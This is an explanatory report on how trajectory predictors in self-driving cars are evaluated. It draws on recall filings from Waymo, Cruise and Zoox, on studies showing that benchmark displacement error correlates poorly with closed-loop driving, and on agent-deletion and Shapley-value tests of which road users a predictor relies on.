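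The rule about making way existed before the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo does not say that the new forecasts were less accurate than the old ones. They may have been more accurate on average but still changed the planner's decision in one important situation. An engineer who checked only the distance between predicted and actual paths could have missed the problem. The remedy, which reached all affected cars by 17 November 2025, made the planner prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over making way.

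In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Most of the reported incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may have been incomplete, or a different fault may produce the same behaviour.

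Errors other than wrong predictions have also recurred after software updates. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in June, but eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November, and that three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

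California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. Waymo's November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month the company was still working on a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

Shared software also lets a company correct an error across its whole fleet at once, as Cruise did two days after the bus crash. This helps only if the company finds the right cause. The repeated freeway updates did not end the problem they were meant to fix, and the school-bus fix may not have either.

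### What the operators do not report

The dates of the six recalls show how late the public learned of each error:

| Recall | Vehicles | Events that led to it | Remedy fully installed | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 22E072, left turn | 80 | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 | 26 August 2022 |
| Cruise 23E029, articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Waymo 24E013, towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 |
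| Zoox 25E019, hard braking | 258 | 24 and 28 April 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 |
| Zoox 25E029, car in driveway | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Waymo 25E084, school buses | 3,067 | From 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |

Five of the six recalls followed collisions. Waymo found the first school-bus event by monitoring its cars in the field, then identified the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The operators' reports on the left turn, the bus, the pickup, the driveway and the school buses do not mention any onboard monitor that recognised the bad forecast. NHTSA's current form has a field for warnings that can precede a defect, but the field is designed for signs a driver might notice. Operators left it blank or marked it "not reported" or "not applicable", so the forms do not show whether an internal alarm went off.

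The same five reports also omit the kind of model that made the forecast. Cruise's explanation of the bus crash sounds like a hand-written rule linking the bus's two sections, but a neural network could have learned the same relationship. None of the operators gives the predicted positions over time or the probabilities of the alternative futures. Without these, an outsider cannot calculate a displacement error, check calibration or repeat the constant-velocity test that the Tempe data allowed. Nor can an outsider tell whether the forecast left out what actually happened or gave it too low a probability, two faults with different remedies.

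The companies also decide what counts as a prediction error, and the boundary is not always clear. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes 62 unnecessary lane crossings near intersections and a recall of 332 vehicles. It lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles as one of the causes. Zoox does not call this a prediction error, but whether the software expects a car to move depends largely on whether it labels the car as parked or waiting in traffic.

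Other recalls more clearly involve problems outside prediction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns cars that could start moving after losing track of a person lying beside them. A predictor can't forecast the movement of someone the car is no longer tracking. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

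### Miles driven and crash rates

Waymo, by far the largest of these fleets, reported in 2026 that it had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously. Its two recalls over prediction involved two low-speed collisions, 12 citations and no reported injuries. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites an earlier company figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's claim that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one-twelfth that of human drivers.

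All these comparisons come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Even if they are correct, they cover crashes of every kind over many software versions. They can show that the fleet has been safer overall, but they are weak evidence about the predictor in the next release. A new release can introduce an error that earlier versions had not shown, as Cruise's did in January 2023 and Waymo's did in August 2025.

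Total mileage can also make an error look rarer than it was. Cruise compared its bus crash with more than a million driverless miles, but the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks, so many of those miles may have come from earlier versions. A fairer rate would divide errors by the number of times cars running that release encountered articulated buses, which Cruise did not publish.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers do the same, but Waymo did not include the figures in its report.

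## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts safe driving

Engineers can test new prediction software on recorded traffic before any car uses it. Public benchmarks use shared recordings and fixed scoring rules to rank predictors, mainly by displacement error. For safety, the ranking matters only if a car also drives better with a more accurate predictor. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by putting several predictors into the same simulated car. It found no reliable link between average displacement error on recorded scenes and the quality of the driving.

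### Eight predictors in a simulated car

Eight of the study's ten predictors ran fast enough to be used in driving the car. Two of these are simple rules that assume an agent keeps its current velocity or acceleration. Two find similar movements in past data and base the forecast on what followed. The other four are neural networks: LSTM, Social LSTM, LaneGCN and HiVT.

The car drove in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with dense traffic. In each experiment, it made 50 trips with each predictor, each along a 50-metre path among randomly placed pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The benchmark errors were calculated from almost 60,000 scenes recorded in the same simulator, so unfamiliar streets cannot explain a mismatch between prediction error and driving performance.

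Tran and colleagues repeated the test with two planners. RVO, the simpler one, picks a speed that avoids collisions if everyone moves exactly as predicted. DESPOT accounts for uncertainty about the future and for how other agents respond to the car. In the main comparison, the simulator paused until each predictor finished its calculations.

The driving score was the average of three measures, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Safety was measured by the share of time steps in which the car came within one metre of another agent, rather than by collisions, because DESPOT rarely caused them. Efficiency was the average speed, and comfort depended on jerk. Because the three measures had equal weight, a car could make up for close passes by driving faster, so a higher score does not necessarily mean safer driving.

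If accuracy fully determined the driving score, the correlation between error and driving score would be −1. The study gives its correlations mainly as differences. The values below are calculated from those differences, assuming that the study measured the total mismatch from −1. This assumption fits the study's percentages and its description of the plots.

| Error measure | Correlation with driving, RVO | Correlation with driving, DESPOT |
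|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded scenes | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recorded scenes | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With only eight predictors, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The +0.65 correlation is therefore no evidence that bad forecasts improve driving. Only the −0.77 correlation, for errors measured while the car was driving with RVO, is significant.

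Tran and colleagues conclude that the difference between recorded and live scenes explains 77% of the mismatch between benchmark accuracy and driving performance with the RVO planner, and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages can't be added to those for other factors, because scoring several predicted trajectories instead of one closes 70% of the RVO gap by itself. When the simulator did not wait for computation to finish, computing time also affected driving performance, at times more than accuracy did.

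### Why a recorded scene cannot show reactions

Suppose a recording shows the car waiting at a junction while a cyclist rides across. If a predictor forecasts that the cyclist will brake, it gets an error of a few metres, but the forecast doesn't change what happens in the recording. In live driving, the planner might act on the same forecast and pull out, forcing the cyclist to brake to avoid a collision. The displacement error would then be small because the car's own move made the forecast come true.

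In a recording, other road users respond to what the original driver did, so every predictor is tested on the same scenes. When a predictor is used to drive a car, its predictions affect how the car moves, and other road users respond to that movement. Pedestrians will walk around a car that often stops and jump back from one that pushes forward. Tran and colleagues call the difference between the recorded scenes and these new ones the dynamics gap.

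Small errors can also build up when the car acts on its own output. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) describes a driving model that always reached its goal at two kinds of intersection in open-loop tests. In closed-loop tests, it covered only 76% of the route when going straight and 45% when turning right, because it drifted a little more each time it replanned.

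### A lower error and a worse plan

Even without any reactions, ADE can rank two predictors in the wrong order. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. The cyclist is half a metre to the right of the ego vehicle's lane and drifts left at 0.5 m/s to get around a parked van. Predictor A gets the cyclist's speed right but misses the drift, while predictor B predicts the drift correctly but puts the speed at 6 m/s.

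| Time | Error of A (sideways) | Error of B (forwards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| ADE | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |

A's forecast shows a clear lane, so the car keeps its speed. Three seconds later, it reaches the cyclist, who is now one metre inside the lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, which puts its right side 0.85 metres from the lane's edge, so it hits the cyclist.

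Predictor B forecasts that the cyclist will move into the lane ahead, so the planner slows the car to 6 m/s by braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds. This leaves the car nine metres behind the cyclist and closing at 1 m/s. B has twice the ADE of predictor A, but its error lies along the road, where the planner has room to correct for it. A's error affects whether the forecast puts the cyclist in the car's path at all. In practice, A would update its forecast as the cyclist drifted, and the car might still stop in time, but it would have to brake later and harder.

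### Pedestrians and the constant-velocity baseline

A low benchmark error is also hard to interpret without a simple method for comparison. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) supplied one. It used ETH and UCY, two standard datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds, and the learned models were tested on scenes they had not trained on.

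A constant velocity model, which uses only a person's last two positions, had an average ADE (average displacement error) of 0.39 metres. The two best neural networks that predicted a single path had average errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres. When each method predicted 20 paths and only the most accurate one counted, the constant velocity model with random changes of direction had an error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for Social GAN, a well-known learned model.

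Much of constant velocity's lead comes from one scene, outside a hotel. Most people there walk at right angles to the main direction in the other scenes, and Schöller and colleagues argue that the networks had learned the direction typical of their training data. Without the hotel scene, constant velocity and the best single-path network almost tie, with errors of 0.42 and 0.43 metres. Social GAN was better than constant velocity in three of the five scenes. The results support the claim that constant velocity rivalled the learned models of the time, but also show how much a benchmark average can depend on the choice of scenes.

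Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, compared predictors on data from a real car. They replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings from a Lexus in Tartu, Estonia, through the car's full driving software. The predictors had to work with tracks from the car's own detector and tracker, including their errors, but the replayed pedestrians could not react to the car.

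When each model predicted one path per person, the constant-velocity model had an average error of 1.61 metres, and the four learned models ranged from 1.75 to 2.59 metres. With five predicted paths per person, the best learned model, GATraj, had an average error of 1.13 metres, but only because the score counted the closest of the five.

The comparison put the learned models at a disadvantage. Zabolotnii and colleagues could not retrain them on the noisy Tartu tracks, so they used versions trained on older datasets. Two of the models do not assign probabilities to their paths, so their single path was chosen at random. Many pedestrians in the recordings also stood still, which favours a constant-velocity prediction. But GATraj does rank its paths, and its most probable one still had an error of 1.87 metres. The study shows that a model with a good benchmark score may not predict as well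 on another city's streets with another car's sensors.

Newer models have since outperformed constant-velocity prediction on benchmarks. *Snapshot* (2024) reports that, counting only the most probable path, its pedestrian predictor had an ADE of 0.61 metres on the large Argoverse 2 dataset, compared with 0.72 for constant velocity. On ETH and UCY, *TrajEvo* (2025) found that constant velocity with random changes of direction beat the other hand-written rules it tested. Rules designed with the help of a language model did better, and specialised neural networks did better still.

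It is less clear whether this accuracy helps a robot move among people. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) ran Social GAN and a constant-velocity model on a robot that balances on a ball. With three cooperative walkers, the best of Social GAN's 20 predicted paths had an average displacement error of 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for the constant-velocity model. The robot's distance from people and its travel time were indistinguishable between the two predictors.

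In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) did find a difference between learned and constant-velocity prediction. With the learned predictor, their delivery robot stayed at least 0.26 metres from people in scenes with three pedestrians, compared with 0.19 metres with constant velocity, but took 14% longer. They ran each predictor only ten times across three crowd sizes, and each of these figures comes from four runs.

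### Closed-loop tests since 2025

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment of Tran and colleagues with stronger predictors. They selected 50 scenes from nuPlan, a simulator built on real driving logs. In each scene, the car and another road user had to avoid reaching the same point at the same time. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for different possible futures and delayed choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 if the car is at fault in a collision.

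| Predictor | minADE on benchmark data | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 to 3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher prediction error, but the contingency planner drove better with it than with any other learned predictor. The single-path planner did as well with simple motion rules as with MTR. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in six of the 50 scenes and the contingency planner in one. Changing the planner improved safety more than any change of predictor could have with the single-path planner.

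The other road users in this test followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so their reactions cannot explain why the rankings differ. The dynamics gap is therefore not the only cause of the mismatch. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that unsteady forecasts contribute to it. Autobot's most probable path often jumped between alternatives from one moment to the next, which made the single-path planner keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between steadiness and driving performance, so the importance of steadiness probably depends on the planner.

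End-to-end systems show a similar pattern. For these systems, displacement error is the distance between the car's planned path and the recorded path of an expert driver, who can be a program in simulated data. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven such systems on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation between displacement error and driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score, 38 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest score, 66.

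Driving can also improve while the learned model stays the same. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a layer that corrects a learned planner's path before the car follows it. On the same 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and the driving score rose from 42 to 56.

Newer models have thus weakened the pedestrian result on benchmarks, but displacement error still does not reliably predict how well a vehicle drives. Researchers continue to rely on it. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, for example, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluate a predictor for unfamiliar cities by minADE and related distances.

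### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are quick to run and test every predictor on the same scenes. Wang and colleagues note that a closed-loop test, by contrast, can take hours per model, and that the same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. A repeatable test lets researchers detect small improvements and check each other's claims. Researchers found through benchmarking that constant-velocity prediction rivalled neural networks, and that later networks overtook it.

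Large differences in prediction error also matter more for driving than small ones. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the simple motion rules had several times the error of the learned predictors and scored clearly lowest with the contingency planner. But the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard are within 8 centimetres of each other, and nothing in these experiments suggests that such a small difference affects driving.

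The strongest evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts safe driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same design but different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. Models trained with more computing power had lower displacement errors and fewer failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training goal at once.

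That is a fair objection to a comparison of eight unrelated predictors. However, a simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure similarity to a human, as displacement error does, so some agreement between displacement error and simulated failures was likely. The result supports using open-loop error to compare larger and smaller versions of one model, but gives less reason to trust a leaderboard of unrelated models.

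### Measures that take the plan into account

Some proposed replacement metrics still use recorded driving but weight each error by its effect on the ego vehicle. Planning KL Divergence (PKL), originally a measure for object detectors, compares the plan a planner makes from the software's output with the plan it makes from the ground truth. CAPO, a control-aware measure, gives more weight to agents that the ego vehicle reacts to more strongly.

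In the cyclist example, this changes the ranking. Given the true future, the planner would slow the car to 5 m/s. Predictor B's forecast leads to 6 m/s and predictor A's to 10 m/s, so the planned speed is off by 1 m/s with B and 5 m/s with A. However, the result now depends on the planner, so a predictor may need a new score whenever the planner changes.

When Tran and colleagues counted prediction errors only for agents likely to affect the vehicle's plan, the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving performance improved by 0.17 with the RVO planner and 0.20 with DESPOT. Measuring errors during live driving improved it by 0.77 and 1.16, respectively. They therefore think that planning-aware measures only partly solve the problem when applied to recordings, because the recorded road users cannot react to the vehicle.

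NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores the car's planned path over four seconds of replayed traffic. Wang and colleagues give its formula as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC measures how well the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures how well it stays on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the overall score zero. The overall score also includes a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight end-to-end systems, the rank correlation between the overall score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90.

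Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision term had a correlation of 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The driving score also rewards progress. It falls by half when the car hits a pedestrian and, under one of the two scoring protocols for Bench2Drive, by 30% each time the car drives too slowly. Two slow stretches therefore multiply the score by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. A measure that predicts this score well therefore does not necessarily predict safety.

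*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic. It treats scores like NAVSIM's as indirect evidence that cannot replace the closed-loop test.

### What simulation leaves out

A closed-loop score depends on how the simulated people behave. In the simulation that Poddar and colleagues ran before their robot trials, constant velocity was more accurate than Social GAN, probably because the simulated pedestrians often walked in perfectly straight lines. Social GAN was more accurate among real cooperative walkers. Poddar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a simulated robot that did not try to avoid anyone was safer than one that did, because the simulated pedestrians gave way so readily. A predictor that expects everyone to yield would score very well in such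 a simulation.

Replaying recorded road users avoids this problem, but the replayed users do not react to the car. If the car brakes where the original driver did not, a replayed motorcycle behind it will run into it. Scores such as nuPlan's exclude many of these artificial crashes by counting only collisions that are the car's fault. The same rule could also exclude real harm from needless braking, such as the rear-end collisions that preceded Zoox's recall.

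Tran and colleagues gave their predictors perfect information about every agent's position, and Bouzidi and colleagues used clean bounding boxes like those a perception system would output. Neither test could reproduce the changing object classifications of the Tempe crash. Both tests also used few scenes. A predictor that completes 50 scenes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of almost 6% in similar scenes. Scenes drawn from existing logs are also unlikely to include a pickup being towed at an angle.

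## Which inputs a predictor relies on

Displacement errors do not show which parts of the scene a forecast depends on. A predictor's forecast that a car will slow down might depend on a pedestrian in front of the car, or on parked cars along the street if slow traffic often went with parked cars in the training data. Two predictors that differ in this way could score equally well in testing, but the one that relies on parked cars would fail on a street without any. Researchers test for such dependence by removing road users from a recorded scene and running the predictor again.

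### Dividing the credit among neighbours

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much neighbouring agents improve the forecast for a target agent. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are pieces of input, and the winnings are the reduction in prediction error. With the sign chosen so that helpful inputs get positive values, the Shapley value of input i is

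φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S) − E(S with i)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, n is the total number of inputs, and E(S) is the error when the predictor receives only the inputs in S. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs. The Shapley value is therefore the average reduction in error from adding input i, taken over all orderings.

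Suppose the target is a car about to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, while another car is parked across the street. The target's past motion stays in the input throughout.

| Neighbours in the input | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| Pedestrian only | 1.0 m |
| Parked car only | 2.2 m |
| Both | 1.4 m |

With two neighbours, each factor is ½. The pedestrian's value is ½ (2.0 − 1.0) + ½ (2.2 − 1.4) = 0.9 metres. The parked car's value is ½ (2.0 − 2.2) + ½ (1.0 − 1.4) = −0.3 metres, so it makes the forecast worse. The two values add up to 0.6 metres, the total improvement from including both neighbours. An exact calculation needs one run for every possible set of neighbours, which is more than a million runs for 20 neighbours. Researchers therefore usually sample some of the orders at random.

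Makansi and colleagues also treated the target's own past motion as an input, and removed it by substituting a stationary past. They then scored each scene by its most helpful neighbour, which in the example would give 0.9 and leave out the harm from the parked car.

They tested three neural networks from 2020 (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and a variant of Trajectron++ with a separate connection to each neighbour. The tests used three standard datasets: the ETH and UCY pedestrian scenes, drone recordings of the Stanford campus, and nuScenes, which contains driving data from Boston and Singapore. On all three, the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as an unrelated agent inserted at random. Removing every neighbour raised the minADE of Trajectron++ from 0.30 to 0.31 metres on ETH and UCY, and left it at 0.49 metres on nuScenes.

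On tracking data from professional basketball games, by contrast, removing the neighbours raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36% and that of the variant by 57%. The networks could therefore learn interactions when the data contained enough of them, and Makansi and colleagues conclude that the usual datasets are poor tests of this ability. The averages could also hide rare cases, because if most people in a dataset walk undisturbed, a predictor that responds correctly to the occasional near-collision will still get a low average score for its use of neighbours.

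### Deleting agents that should not matter

In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo deleted the road users that should make no difference to a prediction. To identify these, five people watched each 20-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in the ego vehicle's place. An agent counted as "causal" if at least one of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of agents met this standard.

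The researchers then removed agents and measured how the minADE of the ego vehicle's forecast changed in each scene. They tested six versions of three networks: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer.

| Agents deleted | Average change in minADE per scene, up or down |
|---|---|
| All relevant agents | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant agents | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
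| All stationary agents | 0.089 m |

Deleting all irrelevant agents changed the six versions' errors by an average of 25% to 38% of their original size. This average counts increases and decreases alike, so it can be large even when the average error barely changes. If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average change is 0.2 metres, or 50% of the average error, which stays at 0.4 metres. The average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, and its forecasts improved in 43% of scenes.

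The change was less than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but in a few it was more than a metre, and it reached eight metres at most. In one scene, deleting the irrelevant agents made MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. In another, a version of the network that had been trained for too long forecast that the ego vehicle would slow down because the road was emptier.

### Why both results can be true

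One study found that neighbours hardly improved the forecasts, and the other found that irrelevant neighbours changed them. These findings are compatible because an input can change a forecast without improving it. Suppose a predictor shifts its forecast half a metre to the left whenever there are parked cars. If the shift brings the forecast closer to the truth in half the scenes and further away in the rest, the average error may hardly change. The same predictor may have learned nothing about pedestrians waiting at the kerb. The studies also used different networks and data, and Roelofs and colleagues removed many agents at once, which accounts for some of the contrast.

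In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues found that some neighbours improved a network's predictions while others made them worse. They calculated Shapley values for five predictors published between 2022 and 2024, then reran each one with only the neighbours that had reduced its error.

| Predictor and dataset | minADE, no neighbours | All neighbours | Only helpful neighbours |
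|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.12 m | 1.05 m | 0.96 m |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.02 m | 0.95 m | 0.88 m |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.22 m | 0.99 m | 0.91 m |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.89 m | 0.70 m | 0.70 m |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.84 m | 0.67 m | 0.67 m |

On nuScenes, harmful neighbours cancelled about half of the benefit from helpful ones. Jost and colleagues present this cancellation as a general flaw, but it hardly appears for MTR and EDA on the Waymo data, where neighbours cut the error by about a fifth. The last column also overstates the benefit of helpful neighbours, because they are chosen using the true path. This selection would find some improvement even if each neighbour's effect were random.

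Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The five copies differed in which neighbours were helpful almost as much as if the neighbours had been picked at random, although each copy gave consistent results when run repeatedly. An operator that retrains its predictor could therefore get the same benchmark score from a network that responds to different road users. For MTR, agents that people had labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast.

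### Objections to the deletion tests

Deleting agents can produce scenes unlike any in the training data, such as a busy car park without cars. A bad forecast may result from the unfamiliar scene rather than from a model wrongly treating parked cars as relevant. Roelofs and colleagues raise this possibility, and two of their results support it. Deleting more agents changed the forecasts more, and randomly removing some stationary agents during training reduced the changes. The researchers also suggest that the networks used parked cars to infer where the road was, even though the input included a map.

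Makansi and colleagues checked their own method for a similar problem by replacing basketball players with players from other games instead of removing them, and the results barely changed. Even an unnatural deletion can resemble a real fault, because a car's sensors sometimes miss objects.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of deleting agents. Four predictors were trained on ordinary scenes, then tested on the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant agents, after those agents had been removed. The predictors' minADE was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. A simple predictor that received neither neighbours nor a map also did 6% worse, although deletion cannot have affected it. These scenes must therefore have been harder to forecast for other reasons too.

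The human labels are also uncertain. In the relevant group, 24% of the agents had been chosen by only one of the five people. They were instructed to include doubtful cases, which should have kept most relevant agents out of the irrelevant group. But the researchers did not expect them to trace indirect effects. If the ego vehicle is last in a queue and the first car brakes, every car behind it slows, but only the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle needed a label.

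Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, add that agents can be irrelevant individually but relevant together. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing only one doesn't change the car's behavior, but removing both lets it go. With both removed, the car's recorded path is no longer the correct prediction for the scene.

To avoid relying on labels, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians and reran each scene without one of them. They compared the true effect of that person on the target pedestrian with the change in the forecast. Across six networks, the average mismatch was 0.02 to 0.05 metres for irrelevant agents and 0.33 to 0.72 metres for agents with a direct effect. The networks mostly underestimated the influence of others, especially when it was indirect.

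Rahimi and colleagues conclude that predictors already cope fairly well with irrelevant agents. This is true in one sense, but a predictor that ignored every agent would have no mismatch for the irrelevant ones. The study's finding that predictors underestimate the influence of relevant agents matters more for safety, and it fits what Makansi and colleagues found. The simulated pedestrians followed a simple collision-avoidance rule in open areas without roads, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to traffic.

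Jost and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the Waymo data with MTR and EDA. Deleting relevant agents changed MTR's error by 62% and EDA's by 73%, while deleting irrelevant agents changed them by 13% and 17%. The difference between relevant and irrelevant agents was clearer than it had been for the 2022 networks, but this doesn't establish a trend because the networks and their training were different.

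### Plausible and faithful explanations

Attention weights seem to offer an easier way to see what many current predictors rely on. A transformer uses these weights to set how much information from each neighbour goes into the target's hidden state. The weights might be 60% for the car ahead and 5% for a parked van, which looks like an explanation of the forecast.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. Later layers may hardly use the information from a neighbour with a large weight, and information about a neighbour with a small weight may have entered through an earlier layer. Jost and colleagues cite research on language processing in which attention weights often did not match other measures of importance.

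Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention. If the weights indicate that the forecast depends on the car ahead, a researcher can delete that car or change its weight and see whether the forecast changes. A faithful explanation can look absurd. If a forecast depends on the number of cars in a distant car park, an explanation that includes this is more useful to an engineer than a sensible-looking one that leaves it out.

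### TPK, a predictor built to be understood

Some researchers build human knowledge into the network instead of explaining the network afterwards. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a predictor that directs its attention to agents it classifies as causal. Its accuracy fell less than that of other models when irrelevant agents were removed. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) go further and impose rules on both interactions and movement. They started from HPTR, a transformer that in one scene gave more weight to a car far behind the target than to the car directly ahead.

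The interaction rule gives each neighbour an importance score based on positions and velocities. It surrounds every agent with an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in the direction of travel. A neighbour scores highly if it is deep inside the target's space, or if the target will move further into the neighbour's space within the next second. A car approaching fast from behind therefore gets a high score, and a parked car that the target has already passed gets a score near zero. The scores add up to 1.

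The network then mixes this score β with its own attention weight α:

combined weight = σα + (1 − σ)β

The network learns the value of σ, which lies between 0 and 1. If its own weight for an overtaking car is 0.1, the rule gives 0.6 and σ is 0.5, the combined weight is 0.35. Training also penalises combined weights that differ from the rule's scores, because the network could otherwise set σ to 1 and ignore the rule.

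Under the movement rules, the network predicts acceleration and turning instead of positions, and a fixed calculation converts these into a path. For vehicles, it limits acceleration and braking to 8 m/s² and keeps the turning radius at or above 3.3 metres. Pedestrians can change direction freely, but cannot accelerate at more than 8 m/s² or move faster than 10 m/s.

On the Argoverse 2 dataset, 88% of HPTR's predicted paths contained at least one step that was physically impossible under these limits. So did 27% of the recorded paths, some of which implied accelerations of around 200 m/s² because of measurement noise. None of TPK's paths contained such steps, because its design rules them out. A physically possible forecast can still be wrong, as the "static" forecasts for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe were.

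### How the researchers tested interpretability

Baden and colleagues tested whether prediction errors were larger when the attention weights differed more from the rule's scores. The correlation was 0.13 for attention trained without the rule, 0.23 with the rule added, and 0.12 in the final model, which also had the movement limits. At 0.12, the differences account for about 1.4% of the variation in error. Baden and colleagues suggest using large differences to alert a safety driver, but such an alarm would miss most bad forecasts or go off constantly.

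The test also provides little evidence about whether people understand the model, because no drivers or engineers judged the explanations. The standard of comparison was the rule itself. In *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, the thesis behind TPK, Baden (2024) reports setting the rule's parameters by hand to match intuition. Agreement with this rule is at best evidence that the weights are plausible.

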